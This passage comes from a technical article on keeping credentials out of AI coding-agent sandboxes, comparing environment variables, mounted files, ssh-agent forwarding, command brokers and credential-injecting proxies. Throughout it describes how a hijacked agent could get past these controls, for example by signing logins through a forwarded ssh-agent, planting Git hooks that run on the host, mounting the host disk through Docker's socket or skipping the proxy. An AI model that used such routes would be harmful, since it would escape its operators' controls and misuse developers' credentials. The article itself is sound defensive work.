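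This happens because, in Linux, a file's contents belong to a numbered record called an inode, and the file's name is only a directory entry that points to it. When Docker mounts a single file, the mount attaches to the inode. Many programs save a file by writing the new version to a temporary file and renaming it over the old one, so that no other program reads a half-written version. The name on the host then points to a new inode, while the mount in the container is still attached to the old one.

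One commenter showed that the problem also occurs without Docker. They used Linux's `mount` command to attach a file at a second path, then changed the original with `sed`, a text-editing command that replaces the file when it saves. The second path still showed the old text. Editing with nano, which writes into the existing file, solved the problem for greg0ire.

caw mounts the login files of Claude Code and Codex individually. Its manual warns that if an agent saves a renewed token by renaming a new file over the old one, the mount will no longer point to the current file. The developer would then see a valid token on the host while the agent in the container keeps sending an expired one.

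Mounting the parent directory avoids this. Each time a program in the container opens the file, it gets whichever inode the name points to at that moment. But the agent can also read everything else in that directory. Mounting all of `~/.claude` to share one login file could expose saved conversations, so it is better to keep the credential in its own directory.

Kubernetes updates mounted secrets automatically, within about a minute according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*. It doesn't update a secret mounted through `subPath`, an option that places a single file inside an existing directory. The program also has to reopen the file to get the new value. If it reads its password only at start-up, it keeps using the old one, as it would with an environment variable.

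### How the two methods compare

| | Environment variable | Mounted file |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can read it** | The program that receives it, every program it starts (by default), other processes of the same user, and anyone who can inspect the container | Any process in the sandbox with permission to open the file, and users on the host with the same permission |
| **How long it lasts** | Until every process that has a copy exits, and in the container's settings until someone removes the container | Until someone deletes the file on the host, or until the container stops if the file exists only in memory |
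| **How to update it** | Restart the program or the container | Change the file, if the mount follows the change and the program reads the file again |
| **Which tools accept it** | Many command-line tools | Tools that have a credential file or a setting for its location |

A stopped container may still hold the token, although Warden's developer claims that credentials are gone when the container stops. Docker normally keeps a container's environment variables with its other settings until someone removes the container. If a command saved a copy of the token in the project folder, that copy remains even after the container is removed. Stopping the container also doesn't revoke the token.

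The choice between a variable and a file often depends on what the tool accepts. `gh` reads its token from a variable, and GitHub considers this the most suitable way to use it in automation. The official Docker images for MySQL and PostgreSQL accept a variable ending in `_FILE` that contains the path of a password file, so the password itself stays out of the environment. Many other programs have no such option. In the systemd mailing list thread, a user had stored the secret as a file but needed its value in a variable, and kept getting the path instead. A small script could have read the file and set the variable, but child processes would then have inherited the secret, and the other weaknesses of variables would have applied too.

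When a tool can read a credential from either an environment variable or a file, the file is usually the better choice. The developer can restrict who opens it and replace the credential without a restart, and a crash report that prints the environment won't include it. These advantages protect the credential from accidents and other programs, but they do very little against a hijacked agent, which can open the file as easily as it can print the variable.

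### When handing over the credential is defensible

Both methods are reasonable when a stolen copy of the credential would be of almost no use to a thief. The clearest case is an automated job with its own token. GitHub's *gh-auth-login* tells users who run `gh` in GitHub Actions to set `GH_TOKEN` from the token that GitHub issues to the workflow. This token stops working when the job ends, and the project can limit its permissions. If the token can only read a public repository, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing it.

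The token's expiry is not enough without narrow permissions, because an attacker needs only seconds to push code with a token that allows it. Guan's attacks took tokens from jobs of this kind. The job may also hold a model key, which keeps working after the job has ended.

For programs that run longer, Kubernetes recommends short-lived tokens that it replaces automatically over the permanent ones it used to issue. A mounted file suits these tokens because an environment variable would still hold the old token after the first replacement.

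A password for a test database is also acceptable if the database runs inside the sandbox, contains only invented data and accepts no outside connections. The agent can already do anything to that database, and the password gives access to nothing else. The developer only has to make sure that no real system uses the same password.

The `gh` example is much harder to justify because a developer's everyday GitHub login can reach many repositories and may stay valid for months. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the container for credentials like this one.

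## What changes when the agent gets a socket instead of a secret?

Whether a socket keeps a credential out of the sandbox depends on what the host program sends back. Some programs return the secret, some return a signature made with it, and others perform the whole operation and return only the result.

### How a socket mount works

A Unix socket has a path like a file, but it stores no data. Two programs on the same machine use it to find each other and exchange messages:

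1. A program on the host creates a socket at a path such as `/run/broker/broker.sock` and waits for connections.
2. Whoever starts the sandbox mounts that path into it. The sandbox gets the socket, but not the host program's files or memory.
3. A process in the sandbox connects to the path, and Linux opens a two-way channel between that process and the host program.
4. The host program can ask Linux for the process ID and user of the caller.
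5. The process sends a request, and the host program answers or refuses it.

According to the Linux man-pages' *unix(7)*, a process needs write permission on a socket to connect to it, so the socket's owner and mode control who can use it. Some older systems ignore these permissions. Linux also has "abstract" sockets, which have a name but no file. Permissions have no effect on those, so an ordinary socket is safer for a broker.

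A sandbox can also get a socket by accident. ssh-agent, which holds SSH keys and signs with them, used to put its socket in `/tmp`, a directory that many restricted programs can reach. OpenSSH (2025) moved the socket to a directory under `~/.ssh` so that access to `/tmp` would no longer be enough to use someone's keys. A sandbox that mounts the whole home directory still gets both the key files and the socket.

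Socket mounts can go stale for the same reason as file mounts. A program can't create a socket at a path that already exists, so it normally deletes the old socket and creates a new one when it restarts. If only the socket is mounted, the container keeps the old one and its connections fail. Mounting a directory that contains only the socket avoids this.

### What the host can check about the caller

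On Linux, the host program can look up the process ID, user ID and group ID that the caller had when it connected. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* manual page, which covers a function that returns the user and group IDs, describes the mechanism as reliable because a caller can change the result only by connecting as a different user. The host program can therefore reject other users without giving the sandbox a password.

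The check is much less useful for telling a hijacked agent from one working as intended, because the agent's shell, its test runner and a malicious dependency usually run as the same user. If the container's user has the same user ID as the developer, the host program can't use that ID to tell the agent's requests from the developer's either.

The host program also gets the caller's details only as they were when the caller connected. Unix sockets let a process hand an open connection to another process, and the host program will still get the first process's details.

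### Why a read-only mount doesn't restrict requests

Anthropic gives a sample command for a locked-down container with no network connection. The container's only way out is the socket of a proxy on the host, and the command mounts that socket read-only. The proxy can still carry every request the container makes to the outside world.

A read-only mount stops the container from deleting the socket, renaming it or changing its permissions. It doesn't restrict messages sent through the socket, because sending them doesn't change the file system. A request to delete a repository passes through just like a request to list its files, and only the host program can distinguish them and refuse the deletion.

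### What the host program sends back

| What comes back | Example | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | A Git credential helper | Copy the secret and use it anywhere until it expires or its owner revokes it |
| A signature | ssh-agent | Log in or sign as the user while it can reach the socket |
| The result of an action | A broker that runs commands | Have the host carry out any command the broker permits |

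A Git credential helper is a program that gives Git a username and a password or token. Git sends the helper the server's name, the helper replies with the login, and Git uses it to connect. Git's built-in credential cache works this way over a Unix socket and keeps the passwords in memory.

Mounting such a socket gives the agent the secret, because any command in the sandbox can send the same query as Git and print the reply. Unlike an environment variable, a helper can still return a fresh token each time, refuse requests for unfamiliar servers and keep a log, but none of this protects a token it has already sent.

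### What ssh-agent signs

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each AI agent in its own small virtual machine, connects the sandbox to the developer's ssh-agent by default if one is running. Giving another machine access to ssh-agent is called SSH agent forwarding. Docker's *Manage credentials* recommends it for Git operations over SSH and for signing commits.

When an AI agent pushes code to GitHub over SSH, the login works like this:

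1. The `ssh` program in the sandbox connects to GitHub. The two sides agree on encryption keys and on a session identifier, which is different for every connection.
2. `ssh` writes a login request that contains the username and the public key it wants to use.
3. It sends the session identifier and the login request through the socket to ssh-agent on the host.
4. ssh-agent signs this data with the private key and returns the signature.
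5. GitHub checks the signature against the public key in the developer's account and accepts the login.

A thief who copied this signature could not use it to log in again, because the next connection would have a different session identifier. The thief could not get the private key through the socket either, because the agent protocol has no request that returns one. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) describes the protocol as deliberately small. It lets programs add and delete keys, list their public halves and request signatures.

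But any process that can open the socket can get its own login request signed, so in the bug-fix task a malicious test library could log in to GitHub or a production server as the developer. Docker applies its network policy to SSH connections from the sandbox, which limits the servers a process can reach directly. An attacker might get around this by relaying the socket to another machine and logging in from there, as Miller describes for compromised servers, but the relay needs its own connection out of the sandbox.

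Closing the socket stops new logins but doesn't undo changes made during earlier ones. The attacker in the METR case added an SSH key to the server, and someone with access to a forwarded ssh-agent could do the same on any server the developer's key opens.

Git can sign a commit with an SSH key so that other people can check who made it. The signature covers the commit rather than a connection, so it stays valid after the sandbox is gone. A hijacked agent could get a malicious commit signed in the developer's name, and the attacker could publish it later from somewhere else.

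### How OpenSSH can limit a key

A developer can set limits on a key when adding it to ssh-agent with the `ssh-add` command. By default there are none.

**Lifetimes.** According to OpenSSH's *ssh-add(1)*, `ssh-add -t 1h` loads a key that ssh-agent deletes from its memory after an hour. This protects a developer who forgets to close a sandbox overnight, but the AI agent can request any number of signatures during that hour. To end access early, the developer can delete the keys by hand or lock ssh-agent with a password. Since OpenSSH 10.0, the developer can also delete every loaded key by sending ssh-agent a signal, which works even without access to the socket.

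**Confirmation prompts.** With `ssh-add -c`, the developer must approve each use of the key in a pop-up window. Miller writes that people seldom use this option and that an attacker can trick them into approving a request, especially if the attacker knows when they are likely to connect over SSH. When he wrote, the window couldn't show which server the login was for.

A coding agent makes this kind of trick easier. The developer expects a prompt whenever the agent pushes code, so a hostile request at the same moment would look normal. Frequent prompts would probably also lead to careless approvals, as they did in Claude Code.

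Some keys are stored on a hardware device that the owner has to touch before each signature. Miller considers these only a little safer, because an attacker can time a request for a touch in the same way. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running coding agents, still uses hardware keys that require a touch for both logins and signing, along with a full-screen message when the key needs a touch. The touch requirement does prevent an agent from using the key while nobody is at the desk.

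Since version 8.9, released in 2022, OpenSSH has let developers use **destination constraints** to restrict a key to particular servers. For example, `ssh-add -h git@github.com ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` adds a key that works only for logging in to GitHub as `git`, the username GitHub uses for everyone.

To enforce this, ssh-agent needs proof of which server the login is for. Every SSH server has a key pair, called a host key. When the developer adds the restricted key, `ssh-add` looks up GitHub's public host key in the `known_hosts` file and gives it to ssh-agent. When `ssh` connects, it sends ssh-agent the server's public host key and the server's signature over the session identifier. ssh-agent checks that signature, reads the login request it is being asked to sign, and refuses if the server, username or session doesn't match.

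This works well against an agent that tries to reach the wrong server. Miller concludes that an attacker with access to the socket can't forge the final destination, but may be able to relay the socket and log in to a permitted server from another machine.

The constraint has no effect inside the permitted server, so a key restricted to GitHub can still push to every repository the developer's account can. A restricted key also can't sign commits, because ssh-agent has to recognise the data as a login request before it can check the destination. A developer who wants signed commits from the sandbox needs a second, unrestricted key, preferably one that no server accepts for logins.

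Destination constraints can also distinguish logins from the developer's own machine from those that come through another server. This depends on `ssh` sending ssh-agent a message when it forwards the connection. Miller warns that ssh-agent can't detect forwarding by tools that don't send this message. A plain socket mount doesn't send it, so ssh-agent would treat requests from the sandbox as if they came from the developer's machine. Running a second ssh-agent for the sandbox, with only the keys it needs, avoids the problem.

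Even the cooperating tools have had a serious bug, which OpenSSH (2026) fixed in August 2026. A locked ssh-agent refused the messages that identify forwarded connections, so someone on a remote machine could perform operations meant only for local use, including using keys with destination restrictions.

### Why run the whole SSH command on the host?

After ssh-agent signs the login request, the sandbox and the server communicate over an encrypted connection that doesn't pass through ssh-agent. This means ssh-agent can't stop the AI agent from deleting files on the server or pushing to the wrong branch.

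A broker that runs `ssh` on the host receives each command before the server does and can refuse it. The sandbox gets only the output and never has a logged-in connection of its own. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a paper that proposes such a broker, argues for this approach because the limits on a signing service are hard to enforce. Destination constraints partly answer that argument, since they restrict which server the agent can log in to. The stronger reason for running the command on the host is that these constraints don't restrict what the agent does once it has logged in.

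A broker on the host can let the agent fetch from ten Git repositories but push to only one, because the command Git sends over SSH identifies both the operation and the repository. To push, Git has `ssh` run `git-receive-pack` on the server with the repository's path. To fetch, it uses `git-upload-pack`. To restrict pushes to a single branch, the broker would also have to read the data that Git sends after the command.

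The main drawback is reduced compatibility with existing tools and workflows. Jin and colleagues accept that people who rely on SSH agent forwarding will have to change their workflows. Git is fairly easy to adapt because it has a setting that replaces `ssh` with another program. But deployment scripts, file-copying tools and code editors often start `ssh` themselves, with their own options, and rely on a normal connection. A developer who wants the agent to explore a server in an open-ended shell session can't list the permitted commands in advance. Commit signing needs a separate service because it doesn't involve an SSH connection.

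### Brokers for other commands

The same approach works for command-line tools that use API tokens. *claw-wrap*, by dedene, describes a small open-source broker that does this. When the agent runs `gh repo list`, it starts a wrapper named `gh` that contains no token. The wrapper sends the arguments through a Unix socket to a background program on the host. That program gets the token from a password store, runs the real `gh` with the token in its environment, and sends the output back to the sandbox.

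Before running a command, the background program checks the caller's user ID, a timestamp and a signature that the wrapper adds to the request. Requests expire after five seconds, so nobody can record one and send it again later. The wrapper signs requests with a secret that it reads from a file inside the sandbox. Any other process in the sandbox that can read the file can sign requests too, so the signature doesn't protect against a hijacked agent.

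dedene claims that credentials never leave the background program. By the project's own description, however, that program passes them to every tool it runs. The secret stays out of the sandbox only if the tool doesn't reveal it and the agent can't take control of the tool.

The most obvious weakness is that the agent chooses the arguments. A broker that passes every argument to `gh` would run `gh auth token` for the agent and send the token into the sandbox. Docker uses the same command to fetch a token for its proxy, which is much safer because the output goes to a program on the host. Some tools can also run other programs. For instance, `gh` can install extensions, and a broker that allowed this would let the agent run code of its choice on the host.

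claw-wrap lets its owner block arguments that match a pattern. The sample configuration blocks `delete --force`, but the pattern would miss a command with a file name between those two words. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a command that the owner forgot about then fails instead of running.

Even a permitted command can be dangerous if the broker inserts text from the agent into it. In older versions of `ssh`, a specially written username could make the developer's machine run shell commands under certain settings. OpenSSH fixed this in version 10.1 and strongly recommends against building `ssh` commands from untrusted input, which a broker does if it inserts an agent's text without checking it.

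A command's output can leak secrets even when nobody asks for them. A tool in debugging mode may print the full request it sent, including the token. By default, Docker hides error messages from the commands that fetch its secrets, and it warns that these messages can contain sensitive information. Preventing such leaks is harder with a command broker, because the agent often needs the error message to fix its mistake.

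An agent that controls a tool's configuration can redirect the tool or change what it does. If the agent can set the environment variable that determines which server a tool uses, the tool may send its token to an attacker's server. claw-wrap can fix the values of such variables so the agent can't override them. It also keeps its configuration file out of the sandbox, because an agent that could edit the file could remove the blocked patterns.

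Files in the project are easier to overlook. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns about Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain points, such as before a push. They are stored in the repository's `.git` folder, and `git diff` doesn't show changes to them. If a broker runs `git push` on the host in a folder that the agent can edit, the agent can write a hook there, and Git will run it on the host, possibly with the token in the hook's environment.

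To prevent this, the broker can work from its own copy of the repository. Docker's clone mode is similar: the agent edits a private copy inside the virtual machine, and the developer fetches the commits from that copy. The agent can't add a hook to the developer's copy, but it can still read everything in the original folder, including `.env` files that Git ignores.

A command broker can use HTTP instead of a Unix socket. nyflyer's *Clawgate* describes one that receives commands this way and keeps credentials on the host. Linux doesn't report the caller's user ID for an ordinary network connection, so this kind of broker needs another way to recognise its callers. The risks from arguments, output and configuration are the same as with a Unix socket.

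### Why Docker's control socket gives away the host

Coding agents often need Docker to build container images or start a test database. The `docker` command sends requests to Docker Engine, a background program on the host, usually through the socket `/var/run/docker.sock`. The easiest way to let an agent in a container use Docker is to mount that socket into the container.

According to Docker, an agent with access to the Docker socket has full access to the developer's environment. On an ordinary Linux installation, Docker Engine runs as root, the administrator account that can open any file. An agent with the socket can use it to start a second container with the host's entire disk mounted inside. Commands in that container can read and change almost anything on the host, including SSH keys, password stores and the files of any broker that runs there.

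Even if the agent's own container has no network connection, no root access and a read-only file system, the agent can use the Docker socket to have Docker Engine create a new container without any of those limits. It can also use `docker inspect` to read the environment variables of every other container on the machine.

Docker Sandboxes avoids this by running a separate Docker Engine inside each virtual machine. The agent can build images and start containers as usual, but if it mounts the "host" disk, it gets only the virtual machine's disk. The virtual machine matters because a second Docker Engine in an ordinary container usually needs a "privileged" mode that removes most of the container's isolation.

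Some MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools, are an exception. Docker runs locally registered MCP servers on the host, and any containers they start run on the host's Docker Engine. An agent that can get such a server to start a container of its choice could therefore regain much of the access that the separate engine was supposed to prevent.

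## How can a proxy add a credential that the agent never holds?

A broker that runs commands on the host has to guard against hostile arguments, configuration and output. If a tool mainly sends HTTP requests, it can stay in the sandbox, and the broker can add only the credential to each request on its way out. This kind of broker is called an injecting proxy.

### One request to GitHub

In the bug-fix task, suppose the agent runs a `curl` command that opens the pull request through GitHub's API. The sandbox contains no GitHub token, only a placeholder, which is a worthless value that stands where the real credential would be. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* follows a similar request through Agent Vault, Infisical's open-source proxy:

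1. `curl` takes the placeholder `__github_token__` from an environment variable and puts it in the request's `Authorization` header.
2. Another variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, contains the proxy's address, so `curl` sends the request there instead of to GitHub.
3. The proxy checks which agent is calling and looks for a rule that matches `api.github.com`.
4. The rule points to a stored credential, and the proxy decrypts the real token into its own memory.
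5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub checks the token as usual and creates the pull request. Its response goes back through the proxy to `curl`.

The request leaves the sandbox with these headers:

```
POST /repos/example/app/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer __github_token__
```

The proxy sends GitHub this version:

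```
POST /repos/example/app/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <the real GitHub token>
```

A command that prints the environment now reveals only `__github_token__`, which GitHub would reject. The agent can still make requests that its user doesn't want, because the proxy adds the token to those too.

Agent Vault searches the request for the placeholder and replaces it with the real credential wherever it appears. Infisical chose this method so that the proxy works the same way whether a service expects a bearer token, a special header or a key in the URL. When Docker Sandboxes has a rule for a service, its proxy writes the whole header itself and ignores any value the sandbox put there. Each service needs its own rule, but the agent can't choose where in the request the token goes.

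A proxy can't find the placeholder with a simple text search when Git logs in over HTTPS, because Git joins the username and token with a colon and encodes the result in base64 before putting it in the header. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the company's agent sandbox, OpenShell, decodes the header, replaces the placeholder with the real token and encodes it again.

### Why the proxy has to end the encrypted connection

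TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS, is designed to prevent machines between the client and server from reading or changing a request. When `curl` uses an ordinary proxy for an HTTPS address, it first sends a `CONNECT` request, which tells the proxy to open a connection to GitHub and pass bytes in both directions. `curl` and GitHub then agree on encryption keys that the proxy doesn't have. The `Authorization` header is inside the encrypted data, so the proxy can't find or replace the placeholder.

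To read the header, the proxy has to answer in GitHub's place. Certificates normally prevent this. A server's certificate links its name to a public key, and a client accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority (CA) on its trusted list has signed it. The operator therefore gives the proxy its own CA and adds that CA to the sandbox's trusted list. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes the result for its hosted sandboxes, and for the GitHub request it would work like this:

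1. The proxy accepts the `CONNECT` request but handles the encrypted connection itself.
2. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` that it has signed with its own CA.
3. `curl` finds the CA on the sandbox's trusted list and accepts the certificate.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder.
5. It opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub and sends the changed request.
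6. It decrypts GitHub's response and encrypts it again for `curl`.

The proxy can therefore read everything the agent sends and receives over these connections, including data unrelated to the credential. Anyone with the CA's private key could also impersonate any website to a sandbox that accepts the CA. 21st.dev adds one root certificate when it builds its sandbox template. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox, and so does Vercel, according to its *How v0 authenticates to Snowflake without exposing the user's OAuth token*. With separate CAs, a key stolen from one sandbox's proxy doesn't work against the others.

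Many programs keep their own lists of trusted CAs, so adding the proxy's CA to the operating system's list isn't always enough. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* names six environment variables that OpenShell sets so that Node.js, Deno, Python's Requests library, `curl`, Git and programs that use OpenSSL's setting trust the CA. If a program doesn't find the CA in any list it reads, it rejects the proxy's certificate and the connection fails.

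### Pointing the client at a local address

A developer can avoid certificates if the client lets them change its base URL, the address it sends requests to. In Claude Code, this setting is `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. If its value is `http://localhost:8080`, Claude Code sends unencrypted requests to a proxy on that port. The proxy adds the model key and makes its own HTTPS connection to Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the setting affects only model requests, so `git push` and `npm install` still connect to their servers as before.

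The healthcare company in Maiti's paper designed a credential proxy that runs in a second container beside each agent's container and holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub and other services. The agent sends model requests to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. Maiti claims that this eliminates the entire class of leaks that the company had found in its settings files and shell scripts, but this is true only for keys that the company stores nowhere else.

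nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, combines a base URL with a token that lasts for one session. Its proxy listens on a network port, where it can't look up the caller's user ID as it could on a Unix socket. Without another check, any program on the machine that could reach the port could use the developer's credentials. nono solves this by giving the agent a session token in place of the API key:

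1. The client sends its request to nono's proxy, with the session token where the API key would normally go.
2. The proxy checks the token and refuses the request if it is wrong.
3. The proxy finds the service's real address in its own list of routes and checks that its host filter allows it.
4. It removes the session token, adds the real credential and sends the request to the service over TLS.

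nono's developers call this the phantom token pattern. The session token is both a placeholder and proof that the caller belongs to the session. Any process in the sandbox can read it and use it, but it works only at nono's proxy, so a thief on another machine would also need a way to reach that proxy.

ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, uses a similar token for each run. It puts the token in the sandbox's proxy setting rather than in the API request, which keeps the proof of identity separate from the placeholder.

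A hijacked agent could bypass the proxy by ignoring the base URL, which is set inside the sandbox, but its requests would then reach the service without the credential. The agent would mainly avoid the proxy's logging and allowlist, and a firewall that blocks direct connections prevents that. Sandbox0's *Keep API Keys Out of AI Agents* (2026), which promotes a competing product, raises this bypass as an objection. Its stronger objection is that the method works only with clients that have a base URL setting.

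### Moving the call into a custom tool

With a custom tool, the authenticated request starts outside the sandbox. The agent calls a tool such as "create pull request" with a title and a branch, and an MCP server on the host sends the request to GitHub with the token. Anthropic's example is a Git MCP server that passes the agent's commands to a proxy on the host, which adds the login before contacting the remote repository.

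This avoids TLS interception and limits the agent to the operations that the tool offers. But someone has to write or install a tool for every service, and programs in the sandbox, such as the test runner and the package manager, can't use a tool that only the harness can call. Infisical prefers a proxy because agents can keep using their existing programs, though Infisical makes the proxy it recommends.

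| | Intercepting proxy | Base URL | Custom tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What leaves the sandbox** | A normal HTTPS request with a placeholder or no credential | An HTTP request to a local address | A tool call through the harness |
| **Needs the proxy's CA in the sandbox** | Yes | No | No |
| **What can use it** | Programs that send their traffic through the proxy and accept its certificate | Programs with a base URL setting | The agent, through its harness |
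| **Work for each service** | A rule | A route and a client setting | A tool |

An intercepting proxy is most convenient for the bug-fix task because Git, `gh` and `npm` can all use it. A base URL is simpler if the agent only needs a key for its model.

### Clients that ignore the proxy settings

`HTTPS_PROXY` is a convention, so it only affects programs that support it. According to Anthropic, `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and Git follow it, but Node.js's `fetch()` ignores it by default. In Node 24 and later, setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` makes `fetch()` follow it.

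If the sandbox allows direct connections, a script that uses `fetch()` sends the placeholder straight to GitHub, which rejects it. Otherwise, the request fails before it reaches GitHub. Neither failure leaks the token, but the cause can be hard to find because the error message may not mention the proxy.

A transparent proxy avoids the problem by redirecting connections at the network level, whatever the program's settings. Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy* shows one setup for hosted sandboxes. All of a sandbox's traffic goes through another machine, which sends connections on ports 80 and 443 (the usual ports for HTTP and HTTPS) to the proxy program mitmproxy. This setup can't inspect the kind of network traffic used by HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, so Freestyle blocks that traffic on port 443, which makes clients fall back to an older version.

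Redirecting a request to the proxy doesn't decrypt it. The proxy still has to present its own certificate, and the program has to accept it.

On Docker, OpenShell turns off networking in the agent's container and carries connections to its proxy over a private Unix socket, so a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy settings. Docker Sandboxes routes all outgoing TCP connections through the host. HTTP and HTTPS go through a proxy that programs connect to explicitly, and the host forwards other TCP traffic transparently. Docker applies its network rules to both routes but assigns credential injection to the explicit proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy settings would probably reach GitHub without a working token.

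### Docker Sandboxes

For each service, Docker's proxy needs the domains to match, the header to add and the value to put in it. A kit, the package that defines an agent's setup in the sandbox, supplies the domains and header, while the developer supplies the value on the host. For example, a kit might configure the proxy to add an `Authorization` header with the format `Bearer %s` to requests for `api.my-service.com`. The proxy replaces `%s` with the stored credential.

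Docker has built-in rules for 11 services. The `github` rule covers six domains, including `api.github.com`, `github.com` and `gist.github.com`. A developer can store a token with `sbx secret set github`, or have Docker get it from a password manager or from `gh auth token` when the proxy needs it. Docker keeps stored tokens in the system's credential store on macOS and Windows. On a Linux machine without a keyring service, it falls back to an ordinary file that other users can't read but the developer's own programs can.

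By default, a stored token is available to all of the developer's sandboxes. Adding `--sandbox` and a sandbox's name limits the token to that sandbox. This is safer for a developer who also uses sandboxes to try out unfamiliar code.

Inside the sandbox, the token's environment variable is set to the placeholder `proxy-managed` because some agents won't start without a key. The placeholder can be any value, since the proxy overwrites the header.

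**Custom secrets** cover services that have no rule and agents that check a key's format. The developer chooses the domains and the variable name, and Docker generates a random placeholder beginning with `sbx-cs-`. The developer can set a different placeholder if an agent expects a key to start with particular letters.

Private npm packages on GitHub need a custom secret because the `github` rule doesn't cover `npm.pkg.github.com`. The developer creates one for that domain, names its variable `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN`, and uses `gh auth token` as its source. The project's `.npmrc` file refers to the variable, so `npm` sends the placeholder and the proxy replaces it with the real token. Because `gh auth token` returns the developer's general login, a separate token that can only read packages would be safer.

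The proxy replaces custom placeholders only in the headers of requests to the listed domains. In August 2026, Docker's instructions still said that the proxy replaced them anywhere in the request, and recommended custom secrets for credentials in request bodies. Anyone who follows those instructions should expect the service to receive the placeholder instead of the credential. Docker calls the feature experimental.

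**Approved domains.** A third-party kit could direct the proxy to send the developer's GitHub token to its author's server, so Docker asks the developer to approve each service the kit would use and the domains that would receive the credential. Docker records the answer, without the credential, in a file on the host, and asks again if the kit requests a new domain. Docker's own kits don't need approval. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated job, the sandbox starts without the credential, even if the kit marks it as required.

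Even with approval, a request goes through only if the network rules allow it. A kit can request credentials for use only during installation. The proxy then stops adding them to requests to the installation domains before the agent starts, unless the agent's own credentials use the same domains.

A container image registry may require the client to fetch a token from another server first. If the proxy sent the developer's password to whatever server the registry named, a malicious registry could steal it. Docker's proxy accepts the registry's own host and some known pairs of registry and token server. For any other token server, the developer has to enter the exact address, and the proxy rejects even a different path on the same host.

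Docker claims that the real values of proxy-managed credentials never enter the sandbox. For OAuth logins, Docker normally replaces the tokens in the login response with placeholders, but a kit can turn this off with the `passthrough` setting, and the sandbox then receives the real tokens.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service handles Git differently from other tools. The setup connects the repository's token to the local Git remote, so Git can push and pull without a placeholder, an intercepting proxy or an extra certificate.

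Calls to MCP tools go through the vault's proxy instead. Each call includes a token that identifies the session, which the proxy uses to find the right credentials. This is the custom tool approach, and the token has much the same purpose as nono's. According to Anthropic, even the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, never receives the credentials.

The vault's protection is better established than the Git setup's, because it is unclear whether commands in the sandbox can read the Git token. Running `git remote -v` in a session would show whether the token is in the remote's URL, the most obvious place for it.

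The two methods also don't cover scripts that the agent writes to call GitHub's API directly. Such a script can't use the vault, which serves only MCP tools, but a general proxy such as Docker's could add a token to its request.

### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell stores credentials in records called providers and gives the sandbox a placeholder for each credential. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real credential only if the network policy allows the destination and the program making the request, and the provider allows the credential to go to that host, port and path.

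For example, OpenShell's GitHub provider allows its token to be sent to `api.github.com` and `github.com`. If a sandbox may also upload files to `uploads.example.com` and a program sends the GitHub placeholder there, the proxy returns an error instead of filling in the token. The second check is recent. A May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed it as future work. At that time, the hosts listed in a provider's profile didn't restrict which requests could receive its credential.

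Google's client libraries require an extra step because, on Google Cloud, they fetch access tokens from a local service called the metadata server. NVIDIA's *Google Cloud* describes running an imitation of this server inside the sandbox, which returns placeholders instead of tokens. The library puts the placeholder in its request as if it were a Google token, and the proxy replaces it with the real token.

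NVIDIA has published conflicting accounts of which credentials enter the sandbox. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) says that the agent receives credentials as environment variables. *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026) says that the agent never has the real key for model requests, but describes other credentials as "injected" into the sandbox when it starts. The technical documentation describes placeholders for all credentials, including model keys.

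The technical documentation is more credible here because it explains where the proxy replaces placeholders and which errors the proxy returns when it can't. The May version also described placeholders in the environment. The other two sources are short promotional pages, where "credentials" may mean the placeholders. A user can settle the question by printing the environment variables inside a sandbox. ZenML encourages its users to make this kind of check by opening the sandbox and proxy containers during a run.

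Real credentials can still enter an OpenShell sandbox. The proxy doesn't change the content of responses, so if the agent calls an API that creates a new token, the agent receives the real token. The agent can also read credentials in project files, and any key that a developer puts in the sandbox because the proxy can't handle the service it's for.

### What replacing a header can't handle

**Signed requests.** AWS uses a scheme called Signature Version 4, or SigV4, in which the secret key never appears in the request. The client uses it to calculate a signature with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a code that only someone with the key can produce:

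```
signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date), region), service), "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The string to sign contains the time and a hash of the request, which covers the method, the path, selected headers and usually the body. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if its result differs.

If the sandbox has only a placeholder for the secret key, the client calculates the wrong signature. The proxy can't fix this by replacing the placeholder with the real key, because the request contains neither. It has to make any other changes to the signed parts of the request first, then replace the signature with one calculated using the real key.

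OpenShell's proxy does this for AWS, and NVIDIA lists `curl` and the Python library boto3 as supported clients. A proxy needs separate code for each signature scheme. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes a proxy that recalculates signatures for Alibaba's own services but doesn't support two of the company's signature types, one for file storage and one for logs.

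**Pinned certificates.** Some programs accept only a particular certificate or public key for their server. They reject the proxy's certificate even if the sandbox trusts the CA that signed it, so the operator has to let their traffic through without decrypting it. OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting does this, and it also turns off credential replacement for that destination.

Services that require a certificate from the client cause a similar problem. The client proves its identity by signing part of the TLS handshake with its private key. If the proxy doesn't intercept the connection, the private key has to be available in the sandbox.

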